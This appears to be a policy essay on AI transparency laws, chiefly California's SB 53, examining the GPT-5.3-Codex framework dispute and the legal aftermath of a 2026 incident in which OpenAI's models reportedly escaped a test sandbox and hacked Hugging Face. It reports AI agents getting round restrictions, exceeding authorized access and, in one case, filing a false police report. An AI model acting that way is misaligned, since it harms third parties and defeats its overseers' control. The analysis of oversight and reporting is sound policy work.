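California's law relies much more on publication. Under SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, a frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026) lists some modest items the report must contain, such as the release date, the intended uses and a way to contact the developer. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* adds the results of catastrophic risk assessments. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

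Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also have to publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. They can't make misleading statements about whether they are complying.

California's law now requires the model cards that firms used to publish voluntarily. When Google sold Gemini 2.5 Pro for three weeks without a card in 2025, it got bad press. A firm that did the same in California now could also face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That is not much money for firms of this size, since one with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than 18 hours.

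A firm could also meet the duty with a fairly thin report. Much of the detail in Anthropic's 200-page cards is still voluntary, including most of what makes them useful to specialists. The provision on safety frameworks may be more powerful, because the state can punish a firm for breaking rules it wrote itself. But *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by ARI, an advocacy group for AI regulation, points out that the law includes no systematic way to check compliance. Enforcement therefore depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. Governor Gavin Newsom, who signed the law, said it "does a little, not enough".

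Other states have followed SB 53 with similar measures, including New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks, with similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. This supports the idea that legislators can build on a voluntary format.

The EU relies less on the public. Developers can sign its code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the code, makers of the most capable models report on their models' risks to the EU's AI Office. In August 2026 the EU gained powers to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine their developers, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news article that Rep. Ted Lieu's office reposted.

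### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of SB 53 came within weeks. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and said it was the company's first to reach "High" for hacking. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore the law, and that OpenAI disputed the claim.

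OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards on models with "High" hacking ability, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they could do. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before release. The accusation depended entirely on OpenAI's own disclosures, because the company had published both the rule and the rating that triggered it.

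OpenAI replied that its framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had clarified the meaning in GPT-5.3-Codex's system card. According to the card, the extra safeguards were necessary only when "High" hacking ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed the model lacked that autonomy, so it said it hadn't needed the safeguards.

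This defence has a weak point even if OpenAI's reading of the rule is right. The company admitted that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts. It had rated the model "High" on hacking as a precaution. If it had been equally cautious about autonomy, it would have needed the safeguards even under its own reading of the rule. The Midas Project also noted that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model had topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

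Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, didn't find the original wording ambiguous at all. The Midas Project argued that if it was ambiguous, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. This seems right, because a published rule can't do much to restrain a firm that can reinterpret it in the same document that announces the model.

In February the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. It doesn't seem to have announced any action over GPT-5.3-Codex since then, though it could still be investigating privately.

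A law like SB 53 could discourage honest ratings, because OpenAI would have faced no complaint if it had rated the model lower. That doesn't seem to have happened so far, as OpenAI later rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High" and Astra "Critical". But OpenAI had not been penalized, so it had little reason to change. A firm could also protect itself by writing vaguer rules. A breach of Google DeepMind's threshold for faster AI progress would be much harder to prove now that the text no longer contains a number. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said that SB 53 requires firms to do little more than adopt a safety plan of their choice and be honest about it.

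### Break-ins that nobody had to report

In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test, and it turned out that SB 53 probably didn't require OpenAI to tell anyone. The law makes developers report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, go through the four kinds of incident, which New York and Illinois define identically:

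| Reportable incident | Did the Hugging Face attack qualify? |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the files that make it work), and a person dies or is injured | No |
| A catastrophic risk comes true | No |
| A developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured | No, because nobody was hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Unclear |

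The last kind of incident must meet several conditions. OpenAI's models got round their restrictions, but they may simply have used every available means to solve the task, without hiding anything. The test was meant to measure hacking ability, and Arnold and Llerena think it was arguably not designed to provoke deception. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* takes the opposite view, that the law expressly excludes this kind of test. The catastrophic risk condition is the hardest to meet, because the attack caused limited financial harm and no injuries.

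California concluded that the attack didn't meet the threshold for compulsory reporting, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Arnold and Llerena object that a developer has to know that an incident reveals a greater danger before it must file a report, when the purpose of reporting is to help people find that out. Even a compulsory report would have contained little more than a date and a short summary, and it would have gone to the state, not the public.

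### OpenAI's warnings as evidence against it

Officials still acted, using older and more general laws. On August 4, two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, state attorneys general sent the company a letter faulting it for failing to confirm that its test environment was really isolated (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). The coalition had 15 states (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of the month (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

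On November 16, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* uses the company's public statements against it in two ways. The state argues that the attack on Hugging Face was foreseeable because OpenAI had been warning of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. It also argues that OpenAI misled the public by promising careful monitoring and secure test environments while breaking its own policies and missing signs that its agents had escaped.

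The prosecutor treated OpenAI's warnings as proof that it knew the danger, which is evidence against the idea that a warning shifts blame away from the firm that gives it. OpenAI may be able to answer these allegations. The result might also be different if the victim were a customer who had read the warning and used the model anyway.

The case also revealed information OpenAI hadn't published. According to the complaint, the company told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta's office says OpenAI refused to give details of every incident and answered subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company had worked constructively with the office and that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem every major lab had identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG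 Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

Four nonprofits filed a broader complaint the same month. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. It covers both Anthropic, which had searched its own records, and Google, which had said nothing until a reporter asked.

Arnold and Llerena warned in July that as long as reporting is voluntary, firms that offer information will face more scrutiny than those that don't. Suppose a firm learns that its agents have broken into another company's systems, and there is a 20% chance that outsiders will find out. If the firm discloses the break-in, it will lose $50 million in legal costs and business. If it keeps quiet and the story gets out, it will lose $150 million. Keeping quiet costs $30 million on average, which is less than disclosing,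 so the firm has a reason to keep quiet.

A legal duty to report, with a $1 million penalty, would raise the average cost of silence to only $30.2 million. The penalty would have to reach $100 million for silence to cost as much as disclosure. But if the chance of discovery rose to one in three, they would cost the same without any penalty. Laws that protect whistleblowers, as SB 53 does, could therefore do more to encourage disclosure than modest fines, as could outside evaluators with access to a firm's records.

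### OpenAI asks for a tougher law

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it hadn't supported until after Newsom signed it. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI was the first major lab to call for changes. OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing, and to strengthen security throughout development. These changes would require firms to take precautions as well as disclose them.

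The monitoring would cover conduct that could bypass another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The Hugging Face attack fits that description well, but some other incidents would not. For example, the nonprofits' complaint describes an AI agent that submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police, which might not require breaking into anything.

*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes a less generous explanation from Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems. He said the proposal could protect OpenAI by imposing costs that smaller rivals couldn't afford. A year earlier, OpenAI had used much the same argument against state rules. The danger to smaller rivals seems limited as long as SB 53's strictest duties apply only to firms with more than $500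 million in revenue, but it would grow if lawmakers extended those duties to smaller firms. Kimura thought the rules could both help OpenAI and be necessary.

Calvin was amused by OpenAI's account of its past support for SB 53 but welcomed the request. He said policymakers are still surprised that a model can be dangerous before release, so it helps for them to hear this from OpenAI. Such an admission can influence lawmakers even if the firm also has selfish reasons for making it.

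The request came in the last days of California's legislative session, with little time to pass anything. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, still listed better reporting of serious incidents among the things California needed to work on.

### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July, after the Hugging Face attack. It would require AI companies to keep the ability to shut down, slow or suspend their models. Representative Ted Lieu, who wanted Congress to pass it by the end of the year, said that advanced models were already hacking other companies without authorization. He was citing incidents that the firms had disclosed, which suggests that their disclosures helped the bill's supporters.

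By December there were broader proposals. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three, none of them law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. One is Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act. Another, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before an advanced model is released. The third, the SAFE AI Act, is still a discussion draft. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models cause.

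The MONITOR Act comes closest to giving the government the power that the FDA has over drugs. Under a law like that, regulators could use a system card as evidence when deciding whether to allow a release. Today, firms usually publish the card with a release they have already decided on.

The federal approach is still largely voluntary. Duball reported in October that companies were beginning to adopt a self-regulatory framework from the White House, even as federal and state investigations of them grew (*OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*).

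### Does voluntary candour delay binding rules?

Some critics fear that voluntary disclosure gives politicians an excuse not to do more. If firms already publish their risks, a legislator may conclude that the problem is under control. Firms can also offer disclosure as a compromise when they want to avoid stricter rules.

California's history fits the second worry fairly well. In 2024, the state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, which would have required safety testing for some models before release. OpenAI and other large technology companies opposed it, and Newsom vetoed it, arguing that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed another Wiener bill, SB 53, which was mainly about disclosure. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that SB 53 became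 weaker after industry lobbying and lost provisions on safety and liability. Wiener told KQED in July 2026 that he still thought the law was strong. By September, Pho reported, he was saying Newsom should have chosen the original bill.

But this doesn't show that system cards delayed stricter rules. Newsom had already rejected the stricter bill, so the choice in 2025 may have been between a disclosure law and no law. The companies' lobbying also explains the weaker text more simply than their candour does.

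By contrast, officials acted quickly after July. Once OpenAI and others had disclosed the break-ins, members of Congress introduced a bill within days, 15 states demanded answers within two weeks, and California sued within four months. Disclosure does not seem to have made these officials complacent. But much of their response was due to the break-ins themselves. OpenAI had been publishing warnings since its GPT-4 card in 2023, and they drew a much weaker response than one attack with an identifiable victim.

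A firm can support regulation in public while lobbying against a particular bill. Miles Brundage, who used to run policy research at OpenAI, wrote in August, "You can't complain about an irresponsible AI race while fighting commonsense guardrails". He noted that some of the companies now asking for regulation had been trying to overturn most state AI laws less than a year earlier. In these cases, the firms' lobbying seems more likely than their openness about risks to have delayed binding rules.

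*Trust but Verify* defends disclosure under SB 53 as a way to gather evidence now so that legislators can write better policies later. This works only if the state collects the right evidence. California will start publishing anonymized annual summaries of critical safety incidents by January 1, 2027, but the first could leave out the attack on Hugging Face because it didn't meet the reporting threshold.
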